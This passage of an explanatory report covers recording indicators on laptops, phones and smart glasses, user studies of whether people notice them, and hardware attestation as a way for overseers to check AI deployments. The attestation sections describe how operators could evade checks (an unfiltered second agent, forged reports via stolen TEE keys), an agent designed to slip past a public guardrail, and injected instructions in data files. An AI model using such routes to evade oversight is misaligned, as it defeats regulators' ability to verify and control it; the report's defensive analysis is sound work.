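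Only the law can constrain the maker. Tamper detection can't, because Meta itself decides how bright the light is and whether it turns on during super sensing. Mark McCreary, a lawyer who advises on AI and security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he welcomed the July safeguard but thought it at odds with the reports about the prototype. He said a cynic might see the announcement as a distraction. There is no evidence of that motive, but Meta is defending bystanders against its customers while considering a product that would observe the same bystanders with the light off. A statute or a regulator could set a standard for when the light must come on and how visible it must be, and neither the wearer nor Meta could change it.

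Some institutions have stopped relying on the light. Kuo reports that in July 2026 New York's courts banned glasses with cameras from their more than 1,240 buildings. Philadelphia's courts later did the same. With a ban, guards don't need to know whether a light works or what it means. They still have to tell whether a pair of glasses contains a camera, and HateAid's complaint suggests that this can be hard.

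## Whether people notice the signal and know what it means

Even a recording light that always works and that nobody can disable protects people only if they notice it, understand it and respond in time. Hamburg's investigators knew where to look and what they were looking for when they tested the light on Meta's glasses, but most people near a camera don't.

### Ten seconds of light

*Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested the light beside a laptop's camera on 98 people, who thought the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each participant spent 10 to 15 minutes reading a passage, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the camera recorded for ten seconds and its blue light came on. Participants then took a short test on paper in front of the same laptop, and the camera recorded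 for another ten seconds.

Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened. They then showed a list of possible events, such as a sound playing or the screen flickering, and asked which had occurred.

| | Computer task | Paper task |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the light or camera unprompted | 27.6% | 0% |
| Picked the light from the list | 44.9% | 5.1% |
| Picked "the webcam began recording" from the list | 33.7% | 5.1% |
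| Looked at the camera, according to the recordings | 48.9% | 4.3% |

A list can help people remember, but it can also lead them to guess. The recordings support the higher figures, although some people may have glanced at the camera by chance. Results did not differ to a statistically significant degree between computer tasks, but with only 20 to 28 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

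Everyone who looked at the camera during the computer task did so within four seconds, and 33 of the 46 looked immediately. Most people at the screen who would notice a light at all would therefore probably notice one that stays on for three seconds, the minimum axoltl described for MacBooks.

The paper task is closer to the situation people fear most, where a laptop is left open in a room while its owner does something else. In a separate survey of 492 people by Portnoff and colleagues, 41 percent said they were comfortable changing clothes in front of an open laptop.

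### How many recordings it takes

A spy who keeps recording gives the victim more chances to see the light. If someone notices 5 percent of recordings, and each is an independent chance, the probability of noticing at least one of *n* recordings is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This first passes one half at 14 recordings, when it reaches 51.2 percent. At TheftTrack's normal rate of a picture every fifteen minutes, that takes about three and a half hours. Someone working at the screen, with a 45 percent chance of noticing each recording, has about a 70 percent chance of noticing at least one of two.

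The chances of noticing each recording are unlikely to be independent, however. Someone who misses the light because the laptop faces away from them will probably miss it again a few minutes later. Some people also notice the light more often than others. Suppose half of them notice one recording in ten and the other half never notice any. The average is still 5 percent, but after 14 recordings only 39 percent of people will have noticed one, and the figure can never exceed 50 percent. An attacker can also choose when to record, for example by waiting until nobody is using the computer or by learning the victim's habits, as Portnoff and colleagues point out.

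In the study's own data, there was almost no correlation between noticing the light in one task and noticing it in the other. But only five people noticed it during the paper task, which is too few for a useful test of whether the two are independent.

### Larger signals on the screen

In a follow-up experiment with 81 people, Portnoff and colleagues added a translucent red camera symbol to the light for 44 of them. The symbol filled the screen and blinked three times, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking, for ten seconds in all. When prompted, 93 percent of this group said they had noticed the symbol during the computer task and 59 percent during the paper task. Among the 37 people who had only the light, the figures were 41 percent and 5 percent.

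The symbol got many more people to notice something, but it did not get more of them to realise what it meant. Of the people who had the symbol, 25 percent said that the camera had recorded them during the computer task, compared with 38 percent of those who had only the light, though that difference could be due to chance. Some people described the symbol as red arrows or shapes.

The experiment has other limits. The symbol differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so nobody can tell which of these helped. The computer task always came before the paper task, so participants who had already seen the symbol may have been watching for it. They also used a laboratory's laptops, and might react differently to a light on their own computers. Ordinary software drew the symbol, so an intruder with full control of the computer could have removed it. Portnoff and colleagues say a real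 version would need hardware support, which is roughly what Apple later attempted with its exclave dot.

A dot is much smaller than their symbol, though, and people seem to miss it even more often than a laptop's light. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators* (Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 120 of the 122 Android users recruited. Participants read Google's description of the indicators and tried a demonstration, then carried out everyday tasks on a simulated phone. In one task, the indicator showed that the app was using the camera while the participant wrote a tweet, and in another, that it was using the microphone while the participant looked for a song. The app had no obvious reason to use either sensor.

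Only 6 of the 120 people who had the indicator on screen while the app secretly used a sensor could say that it had done so and when. Of the 33 who regularly used a version of Android with these indicators, 4 could.

Distraction may not fully explain why participants missed the indicator. Afterwards, Guerra and colleagues showed them screenshots of the task, including one with the indicator visible, and let them change their answers. Of the 59 who had missed the camera indicator, 6 picked the right screenshot. Of the 55 who had missed the microphone indicator, 4 did. But participants could keep their first answer by moving on, so some may not have looked carefully.

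The same team then tried a pop-up message with a red icon and the app's name, along with pulsing red bands at the sides of the screen. In a second experiment with 38 people, 16 of the 19 who had the pop-up noticed hidden use of the camera, while none of the 19 who had the standard indicator did. For hidden use of the microphone, 11 noticed with the pop-up and 4 with the standard indicator. All of them had just learned about the pop-up, and some had taken part in the first experiment, so these results probably overstate how well it works.

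People who are concentrating hard can miss even a more striking indicator. In *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, Guerra, Milanese and colleagues (2024) used phone cameras to track where 29 students looked while an indicator was on screen for eight seconds. During a quiz, students looked at the standard Android indicator for about one second on average, and at a larger pulsing disc for about two. During a game, they didn't look at the standard indicator at all, and looked at the disc for only a fifth of a second. Phone-based eye tracking is imprecise, and the researchers discarded 40 of their 174 observations, many because students finished a task too quickly. But the difference between the quiz and the game was large. An app could therefore hide its use of the camera by recording while its user was absorbed in a game.

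### Seeing the signal without understanding it

A light or dot has no words on it, so people interpret it by what is around it. In *I'm trying not to get hacked* (Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities used a phone on which the researchers had started recording the screen and sound. Four of them interpreted the microphone indicator by the Wi-Fi or battery symbol next to it. One guessed that it was "for charger", because orange usually meant a low battery on his own devices. Five interpreted the screen-recording indicator by the clock it surrounded. The study had no comparison group and is too small to show how common these mistakes are, but the reasoning is sensible, and anyone who hasn't learned the colours could make the same mistake.

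People can also know that a camera is on but be wrong about why. In the survey by Portnoff and colleagues, 19 people said their camera's light had come on when they weren't using it, and 18 of them thought this was normal or the result of human error. They may well have been right, since many ordinary programs turn on the camera. But a victim of spying would see the same light, as the Lower Merion students did, and might dismiss it for the same reason.

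An indicator can reduce this ambiguity by naming the app, as the pop-up did. This requires the operating system to identify the responsible app, and the microphone flaw that Tsytsarkin found in iOS shows that it can get this wrong.

### What people do next

Some designers have assumed that a person who understands the signal will know how to react. *AuDroid* (2016) describes an Android system that shows an icon whenever an app uses the microphone and blinks a light if the screen is off. Its designers wrote that they "rely on the user common sense" to avoid discussing private matters while the signal is on. This might work for someone alone with a phone for a few minutes, but if a speaker in the kitchen listens all day, people can't avoid private conversation for that long.

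When Portnoff and colleagues asked participants what they would do if their own webcam started recording unexpectedly, the most common answer was to cover the lens, closely followed by getting help. These answers are hard to reconcile with the 18 people who had seen their light come on and thought little of it. The question told participants that the recording was unexpected, which they would have to work out for themselves in real life.

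The only person in the survey who reacted covered the lens with black tape. That person's computer had a virus that demanded money and turned on the camera to frighten its victims, so the attacker had already explained why the camera was on.

### Bystanders and smart glasses

There is much less evidence about how often bystanders notice the light on smart glasses. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a two-week diary study of people who wore such glasses, but notes that the study recorded the wearers' accounts of bystanders, not how many bystanders detected the recording. Most of the other research covers people's opinions of the light.

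Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses in mainland China. Only 41.3 percent of the bystanders and 35.3 percent of the wearers considered the light sufficient. They gave similar reasons:

| Problem with the light | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Too small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
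| Meaningless to people who don't know it | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| A wearer can deliberately cover it | 41.3% | 30.6% |

Only 6.1 percent of bystanders thought a light alone was enough, so even many people who rated the light as sufficient seem to have wanted something more. The most popular addition was a sound, which 71.7 percent of bystanders and 58.6 percent of wearers supported. Bystanders were keener than wearers on automatic alerts to their phones, while wearers preferred to tell people themselves.

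Wang and colleagues had shown all their participants photographs of the light and explained what it meant, so the survey can't show how many people on a street would notice or understand it. More than 80 percent of them had a university degree, and the researchers recruited the bystanders through university mailing lists.

The bystanders also said how they would respond to being recorded in six imagined situations. Depending on the situation, 52 to 80 percent said they would avoid the camera, and 26 to 51 percent said they would ask the wearer to stop. In a meeting with colleagues, 35 percent said they would put up with it, compared with 10 to 15 percent in the other situations. These are intentions rather than observed behaviour, and each question began by telling people that someone was recording them. The results suggest that many bystanders would act on a signal if they received it, but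 that some would feel unable to object at work.

A sound may be a less effective signal than its popularity suggests. *Aware* (2016) reports a phone experiment, mostly with students, in which only 18 percent of participants correctly noticed a shutter sound when an app secretly took a picture. Two participants wondered whether something or someone was taking a screenshot. People hear so many clicks and chimes that one more may not stand out.

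Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality*, looked for signals that would reach someone who is reading, wearing headphones or facing the other way. Eight researchers and experienced users devised five indicators for headsets and smart glasses:

- a large message on the front of the device
- a live view of the recording on the front, with the faces it has captured in the past minute
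- an alert to every phone nearby
- an alert to the phone of whichever person the wearer looks at
- a light and tone that grow stronger as recording starts and when the camera detects a bystander

Seven other people then rated written descriptions of the five designs. They rated the two purely visual designs poorly and generally preferred the alert triggered by the wearer's gaze. They ranked the growing light and tone near the bottom when they imagined paying attention, and one called it an "unnecessary disturbance", but they ranked it higher when they imagined being distracted. The team had calculated that it needed 28 raters, and it ran no significance tests, so these results are preliminary. To send the gaze-triggered alert to the right phone, the glasses would have to know which phone belongs to the person in view, and this could be more intrusive than the recording.

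An indicator light doesn't tell blind people that a camera is recording. Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2022) surveyed 90 people with visual impairments, 50 of them completely blind, and 96 sighted people in *If sighted people know, I should be able to know*. In each of 12 situations, between 70 and 90 percent of the blind respondents said they could seldom or never tell that someone was using a camera. Most sighted respondents said they could at least sometimes tell when someone was using a phone camera or security camera, but they were less confident about smart glasses.

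Zhao and colleagues also interviewed 16 of the visually impaired respondents. Six listened for shutter sounds, which are hard to hear in noisy places and which camera users can often mute. Eight relied on people mentioning the camera. Some with partial sight could see an indicator light, and they assumed that glasses showing no light were ordinary ones. One blind interviewee said she could ask someone to stop filming, but there was "no way for me to verify" that the camera was off, whereas a sighted person can at least look for the light, even if it isn't reliable.

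### A light that is always on

Johnson and colleagues use the term habituation for when people respond less to a notification because they encounter it so often. Habituation is especially likely with AI assistants that watch or listen continuously, but even someone who kept checking their lights would learn little from them.

In information theory, the less probable an event is, the more information it conveys. An event with probability *p* conveys log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin toss conveys one bit. If a lamp is on 95 percent of the time, seeing it lit conveys about 0.07 bits, while seeing it dark conveys about 4.3 bits. If the lamp is on only 1 percent of the time, seeing it lit conveys about 6.6 bits.

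The lamp on an always-on assistant can be perfectly accurate and still be almost useless for detecting an intruder who is using the microphone. Suppose an intruder would certainly turn the lamp on, but the assistant's ordinary work already keeps it lit 95 percent of the time. Seeing it lit then multiplies the odds of an intruder by 1/0.95, an increase of about 5 percent. If ordinary use lit the lamp only 1 percent of the time, seeing it lit would multiply the odds by 100.

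People nearby may also care more about what a system can infer about them than about whether its sensor is on. Lee, Sato and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind*, studied cameras that run continuously to tell blind wearers about approaching pedestrians. Sighted people were generally positive about this use but became more reserved after learning what the system could infer about them. Many objected to it reading their facial expressions, which blind participants wanted to know. A recording light looks the same whether the camera is detecting a person or guessing that person's age and mood.

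One remedy is to signal less often. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), a week-long study of 36 phone users, proposes reducing habituation by not asking people about access that is expected, reversible or of no concern to them. An assistant's light could similarly come on only when the assistant does something unusual, such as sending a recording to another company. But software would have to determine what counts as unusual, a weakness shared by a light that signals when smart glasses keep a summary.

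Another remedy is to make the sensing less continuous. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a design that records only when speech triggers it and has a visible indicator. When 150 people judged it from videos, it did better than continuous recording on some measures of privacy and social fear. Its indicator would be informative in a quiet room, but in a busy office, where somebody is always talking, it would be on nearly as often as the indicator of a device that records continuously.

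According to Android's *Privacy indicators*, Android's indicators now also appear when an app uses the phone's location. This lets people see tracking they couldn't see before, but someone who navigates by phone will see an indicator for the whole journey and may pay less attention the next time one appears for the microphone.

### Trusting a dark light

An indicator can also leave people worse off than having none. People who believe that an unlit indicator means nobody is recording may stop covering the lens or closing the laptop. The Lower Merion employee who saw no need to cover the camera reasoned this way, but tape would have worked even against the attack that Brocker and Checkoway later demonstrated.

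Researchers have seen people relax in a similar way with another privacy device. In *A Two-Week In-the-Wild Study of Screen Filters and Camera Sliders*, Tjeldflaat and Romare (2026) gave 22 people a filter that makes a phone's screen hard to read from the side. After using it, participants reported taking other precautions less, such as shielding the screen with a hand. Relaxing like this is reasonable if the protection works, but dangerous if it has failed without people knowing or never covered the risk they had in mind.

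In the laptop experiments, 5 of the 24 participants who had previously seen a webcam turn on unexpectedly noticed the indicator during the computer task, compared with 81 of the 143 others. Portnoff and colleagues found this puzzling and suggested that the first group had come to rely on their own precautions, since 29 percent of them covered their cameras at home, compared with 10 percent of the others. They may also have seen the light come on before without any harm and learned to ignore it. The group is small, and neither explanation has direct support.

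The closest precedent is the padlock that web browsers have displayed beside a site's address. The padlock meant that the connection to the site was encrypted, so nobody along the way could read the traffic, but a fraudster's site could have one too. Portnoff and colleagues summarise earlier research showing that people tended not to notice the padlock, and that those who did often thought it meant the website itself was secure.

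People may likewise take a dark camera light to mean that nobody is watching or listening, when at best it means that the camera is off. The microphone could still be on, or software could be copying the screen. On Apple's HomeView, even the camera may be running.

In the research on the padlock, people also did not change their behaviour when it was missing. This is a concern for the mute lights on smart speakers, because a dark light protects owners only if they notice that it is dark and stop talking.

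## Signed hardware reports of what software is running

Remote attestation, a signed report of what software a machine has loaded, is an indicator for overseers who can't see the machine. A program checks the report, so nobody has to be watching at the right moment.

Cloud providers already offer signed hardware reports to customers who want their data processed in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that shuts out the provider. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE can sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. An AI overseer would use the same kind of statement to check on the company running the AI.

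### Measuring, signing and comparing

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, divides the work among three parties. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, summarises the scheme. An attester is the machine that produces the evidence, a verifier judges it, and a relying party decides what to do about the verdict. An overseer can be both of the last two. The check goes like this:

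1. As a program loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. This number is the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number together. A certificate from the chip maker shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
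4. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the random number, then compares the measurement with an approved value.

The random number prevents replay, in which an operator saves a good report and sends it again after changing the software.

A computer loads many pieces of software as it starts. Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that combines their measurements into a running total:

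rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the hash of the *i*-th piece of software, ‖ joins two numbers end to end, and H is the hash function. The final total depends on every piece and the order in which they loaded. Software can add to the total but can't set it to an arbitrary value, so a malicious program can't erase the measurement the machine took before running it.

The signed report can also include the chip's identity, its firmware version and its configuration, according to *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026). The verifier compares these with a written policy. For instance, an overseer could reject a genuine chip because its firmware has a known flaw.

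### An overseer checks a safety filter

Suppose a regulator requires a bank to run its customer-service agent behind an approved safety filter. The approved program contains the filter and passes every message to and from the agent through it. The program's code is public, so the regulator can compute the correct hash without asking the bank. The bank starts the program in a TEE, which measures it, and then loads its private agent.

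The regulator sends a question and a random number. It gets back an answer and a signed report containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the question and answer. What the regulator learns depends on what the bank has done:

| What the bank does | What the regulator finds |
|---|---|
| Runs the approved program | Every check passes |
| Weakens the filter | The measurement differs from the approved value |
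| Sends a report saved from last month | The random number is wrong |
| Changes the answer after the filter has passed it | The hash of the question and answer doesn't match |
| Runs a second agent without the filter on another server | Every check passes |
| Finds harmful wording that the filter doesn't recognise | Every check passes |

If nobody has broken the chip's protections, a passing report proves that a genuine chip loaded exactly this program. The program's public code puts the question and answer into the report, so the report also proves that this program produced this answer. The random number shows that it did so recently.

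The report doesn't prove that the program behaves well, since a badly designed filter has a hash just as a good one does. The agent behind the filter is also unpredictable. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. If the regulator wants to know which model the bank uses, the machine has to measure the model too, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this.

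The report also covers only one machine, so it cannot rule out software running elsewhere. Similarly, a laptop's camera light may cover one camera while an infrared camera beside it records. The bank's customers could protect themselves by demanding a report with every answer, but the regulator would still not know about agents that never talk to customers.

The first measurement may not cover everything, even on the machine in question. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) explains that a virtual machine keeps loading drivers and programs after it starts. Newer designs add a simulated TPM to extend the record.

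The regulator also needs to know that its connection ends at the machine it has checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which examined seven ways of tying the report to the connection and found that none stopped an attacker from diverting the client to a different machine. The fault affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. However, Sakurai argues in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that the stronger methods fail only if a private key leaks, which under Sakurai's assumptions requires physical access to a machine.

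### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a working system much like the one in the bank example. A guardrail is a safety filter. The researchers, from the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, wanted to let people check a stranger's AI agent before trusting it. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and send messages, in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. People chatting with it on Telegram could ask for a signed report. The measurement covered only the public program around the agent, so the developer could keep the agent's design secret.

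The team simulated three kinds of cheating by changing a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. The check caught every change. Any correct implementation should detect such simple changes, so the result shows that the system works as designed but not that it would withstand a skilled attack on the TEE.

Running in the TEE made filtering and answering 25 to 38 percent slower. In the test of a content filter, for example, the agent took an average of 2.8 seconds to answer instead of 2.1. Creating the report added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took about five thousandths of a second. Cost was a bigger obstacle. The server cost only 19.2 cents an hour, or about $138 a month, but that was more than 18 times the price of an ordinary server that could run the same agent, mainly because everything in the TEE had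 to fit in memory.

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. By their own figures, the content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of unsafe messages, and 41 percent of the messages it flagged were safe. A user could therefore receive a valid report for a conversation containing unsafe messages that the filter missed.

They also warn that a malicious developer can study the public filter and design an agent to get around it. Their example is a financial news agent that gives misleading advice with a valid proof attached. Keeping the filter secret would make this harder, but then users couldn't compute the approved measurement themselves. A flaw in the measured program could also let the agent, which the TEE does not measure, run commands and bypass the filter. To reduce that risk, they suggest letting the developer load only written instructions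 for the model, not executable code.

Another limit is that Jin and colleagues' test system ran Llama Guard and the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, on outside services instead of in the TEE. The measured program sent text to these services and can check that it has reached the genuine ones, but users have to trust them to run the right models. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to do so.

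### Tying an agent's records to its machine

A regulator investigating a harmful action will want to know what the agent did and who approved it. Sokolov, a researcher at the Tyche Institute in Tallinn, starts from a record called an action evidence package. It lists each action, the person or rule that authorised it, and the outcome. The agent's own software signs the entries and links them so that later changes can be detected.

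The operator controls the software that writes the agent's record of its actions, so if the operator has secretly replaced the approved model, the record can be complete and correctly signed but still misleading. Sokolov compares this record to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and proposes adding the equivalent of a flight recorder, which somebody other than the crew builds and reads. When the agent records an action, the machine's security hardware signs a hash of the outcome together with a fresh random number and the measurements of the loaded software.

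The investigator then gets two verdicts. The first says whether the action was authorised, unauthorised, or impossible to judge because the record is too incomplete. The second is "attested" if the machine's software matched the approved values, "contested" if it didn't, and "expired" if the evidence is out of date. Sokolov is most interested in actions that are authorised but contested, because the record shows no problem while the hardware evidence shows that the machine was not in the state the operator described.

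Sokolov tested this on one workstation, using a program that imitated a TPM, an invented action record and a stand-in value for the AI model. The check accepted the valid case and detected a changed model, an old report and a forged outcome. This shows that the parts work together, but as Sokolov acknowledges, an imitation TPM can't show how secure a real one would be.

The method also can't show that the model would give the same answer again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an investigator who reruns the recorded question may get a different answer. The signature only links the original answer to the state of the machine at the time.

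### Comparing an agent's behaviour with its job

A signed measurement doesn't help if an attacker takes control of an approved agent while it is running. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on the large shared computers that scientists use. For instance, an attacker might hide instructions in a data file. An agent that reads and follows them still has its user's valid login and permission to open their files, so ordinary access controls don't stop it.

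AEGIS, a system published in November 2026, gives each agent a profile based on its authorised job. The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and how much data it may send. Software in the kernel records what the agent does, and a collector sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares each summary with the profile and can have the agent slowed down, cut off from shared files, paused or stopped. It also compares agents with one another, since one might leave data in a shared folder for another to send out.

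Li and colleagues built AEGIS and tested it on a single server against four kinds of attack, running each three times. AEGIS detected all of them, typically in half a second. By then the attacks had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, partly because they tried to send so little data. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could move more than 60 megabytes in half a second.

The rest of the evaluation used simulated runs. AEGIS raised no false alarms across 42 legitimate actions, a small sample. It missed an attack through a compromised tool unless the researchers turned on an optional layer that searches for known malicious instructions.

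AEGIS uses the word attestation more loosely than the other two projects. Its evidence comes from monitoring software, and Li and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the kernel, the collector or the job scheduler. An intruder who controls the kernel could presumably falsify the summary, much as Predator hid the iPhone's recording dots. Conventional attestation could check that the machine started with the right kernel and collector, and Li and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary.

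| | What a good report means | How its designers tested it | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The approved filter program produced this answer | Working agent in a commercial TEE | Amazon and any outside AI services |
| Sokolov's proposal | This recorded outcome belongs with this state of the machine | Small trial on an imitation TPM | The chip maker and the verifier |
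| AEGIS | The agent stayed within its job's limits | One real server, plus simulations | The kernel, the collector and the scheduler |

### Attacks on the memory of servers

All conventional attestation depends on the hardware protecting its measurements and keys, and researchers have repeatedly broken that protection. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's main server TEE, cites attacks dating back to 2018. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted AI models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

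Three attacks published in 2025 were especially damaging because they were cheap and had no practical software fix. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. TEEs encrypt their data in memory, but the server versions always encrypt the same data at the same location to the same result. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and sometimes work out secrets from them.

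The weakness was a design compromise. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers had stronger encryption but protected only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel accepted weaker encryption in the server version so that it could protect a terabyte.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) identifies the universities behind the first two attacks. Particle.news's *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer* reports that WireTap obtained Intel SGX attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues carried out TEE.fail.

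| Attack | Researchers | Access and budget | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Limited physical access; about $50 | Confidential data in Intel and AMD TEEs on servers with older memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Physical access; under $1,000 | A key for signing Intel attestation reports, also on older memory |
| TEE.fail | Mostly Georgia Tech and Purdue | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Intel signing keys and secrets from an AMD TEE, on current servers |

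Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs had cited the expense as a reason not to worry.

Losing a signing key is worse than losing one server's data because a stolen key can produce false signals for other machines too, whereas disabling a camera light affects only one laptop. With an Intel key, Chuang and colleagues signed reports for software that was running without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for AI chips by presenting a report from a different computer. In the bank example, the regulator would see a perfect report for a filter that wasn't running.

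The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a further attack from September 2026, in which a device costing less than $200 makes a server's memory keep old data when it should store new data. The processor can't detect this because these TEEs don't check that encrypted data is current. An attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the machine. On an up-to-date Intel system, the researchers replaced the start-up measurement, so a virtual machine under their control could pass as an approved one.

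### What the chip makers refuse to cover

Intel wrote in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for not planning any mitigation. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. Sakurai considers waiting for better hardware unrealistic.

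The companies had never promised protection against somebody with access to the server. They assume that the server is in a guarded data centre and that the customer trusts the operator to keep intruders out. That is reasonable for a hospital renting space from a large cloud provider. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many people use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator.

Overseers of AI companies are in that second group. An AI company that runs its own data centre has unlimited private access to its servers, just as the owner of smart glasses can tamper with the recording light at home. The exclusion therefore covers one of the main adversaries an overseer would worry about. Such a company could easily afford a few hundred dollars of equipment, but it would also need skilled staff who were willing to cheat and keep quiet about it.

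Ordinary attestation identifies the software but not where it is running, so one partial remedy is to check who has the machine. Every chip in the main server TEEs has a unique identifier, and under Sakurai's TEE Anchor an organisation signs the identifiers of the chips it manages. A verifier then accepts a report only if the chip is on the organisation's list, which adds about five milliseconds to the check. A key stolen from a server the organisation does not manage would no longer be enough to forge an acceptable report. Intel and AMD have comparable schemes for their own chips.

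This helps if the AI company rents its servers from a provider that the overseer trusts, but not if the organisation signing the list is itself under suspicion. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what an overseer needs. Several independent organisations jointly keep a register of chips and their locations, and members may visit a machine before approving it. Sakurai regards this as costly, but it gives the overseer evidence beyond the operator's word. Tamper-proof enclosures around the chips would address the same problem at the machine itself.

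### Attacks without opening the server

Chip makers fix flaws that attackers can exploit through software. For example, Intel (2026) released firmware updates in August for high-severity flaws in TDX, its TEE for virtual machines. But an operator can exploit such flaws until the fix arrives, and some of them undermine the attestation report.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP. Mior, from researchers at ETH Zurich, interferes with SEV-SNP while it is starting up. The attacker must control the server's start-up firmware and the software that manages its virtual machines, as the server's operator normally does. The researchers read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious virtual machine produce reports that described a harmless one. AMD lists a firmware fix dated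 August 12, but when the attack became public in November, AMD still planned to deliver the full update to server makers in December.

An overseer could reject reports from chips with older firmware, provided that the reported version number is accurate. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) found a way around this check on Milan, one generation of AMD's server chips. The attack used a flaw in old firmware to extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, without touching the hardware. Someone with that secret could presumably sign reports that list newer, safer firmware than the chip is running.

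### Trusting the chip maker

Even if every TEE were unbreakable, attestation would still require trusting the company that made the chip. The maker designs the hardware that takes the measurements and issues the certificate showing that the chip is genuine. Sakurai notes that the maker also knows either the signing key or the secret used to derive it. A dishonest maker, or one acting under a government's orders, could in principle sign a report for software that never ran. Sokolov accepts this objection, writing that attestation changes who must be trusted but does not remove the need for trust.

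Moving trust from the operator to the chip maker can still be worthwhile if the maker has less reason to lie. A maker that forged reports for one customer would gain little and could lose the trust of all its other customers. None of the breaks described above involved a dishonest manufacturer.

This reply is weaker when the two parties are the same. In Proof-of-Guardrail, Amazon supplies the TEE, runs the server and provides the certificate. Jin and colleagues consider this an advantage because developers who already use Amazon's cloud don't need another company as auditor. But this arrangement would be a poor basis for overseeing Amazon. Google likewise develops AI models and designs chips to run them, so an overseer relying on attestation rooted in Google's hardware would have to trust the company being overseen.

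Another reply is to let outsiders inspect more of the design. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* cites recommendations, including some from national cybersecurity agencies, that the firmware for protected virtual machines should be open source and that attestation should follow common standards. Public firmware would make both accidental and deliberate flaws easier to find. It wouldn't show that a particular chip matches its published design, or stop the maker from misusing a key.

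TEE Anchor requires an organisation's signature as well as the maker's. The organisation can withdraw its approval of a chip immediately, without waiting for the maker to act on a reported break. To issue a false report, the maker would have to include the identifier of an approved chip, but this is only a small obstacle because the maker knows those identifiers.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the chip maker. They are mathematical proofs that a computation followed the stated steps, and anyone can check them without trusting the machine that did the work. Jin and colleagues describe them as requiring too much computation to be practical, so they used a TEE instead. A proof would also cover only the computation it was made for, so the bank could still run a second agent without the filter.

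## Showing that an AI agent is acting

Even a flawless report of what a machine has loaded doesn't show who or what caused a particular click. A lamp can show that a camera's sensor has power by following the current, but no wire carries a signal for whether an AI agent caused an action. A click reaches a program as a short message giving a position and a button, and a hand on a mouse, a script and a language model can all produce the same message.

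### Three cases

When an agent controls the cursor, its clicks arrive without the electrical signals that a mouse sends to the computer, so hardware could in principle detect them. This would not be enough to identify an agent, because remote support tools, test scripts and accessibility software also generate clicks without a mouse.

The cursor may also stay still while an agent works. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that on recent Macs the company's AI model, Claude, works in background windows by default, without taking over the user's pointer or keyboard. Claude also tries a connector, which is a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack, and then a browser before it uses the screen. A light triggered by cursor movement would therefore stay off during much of this work.

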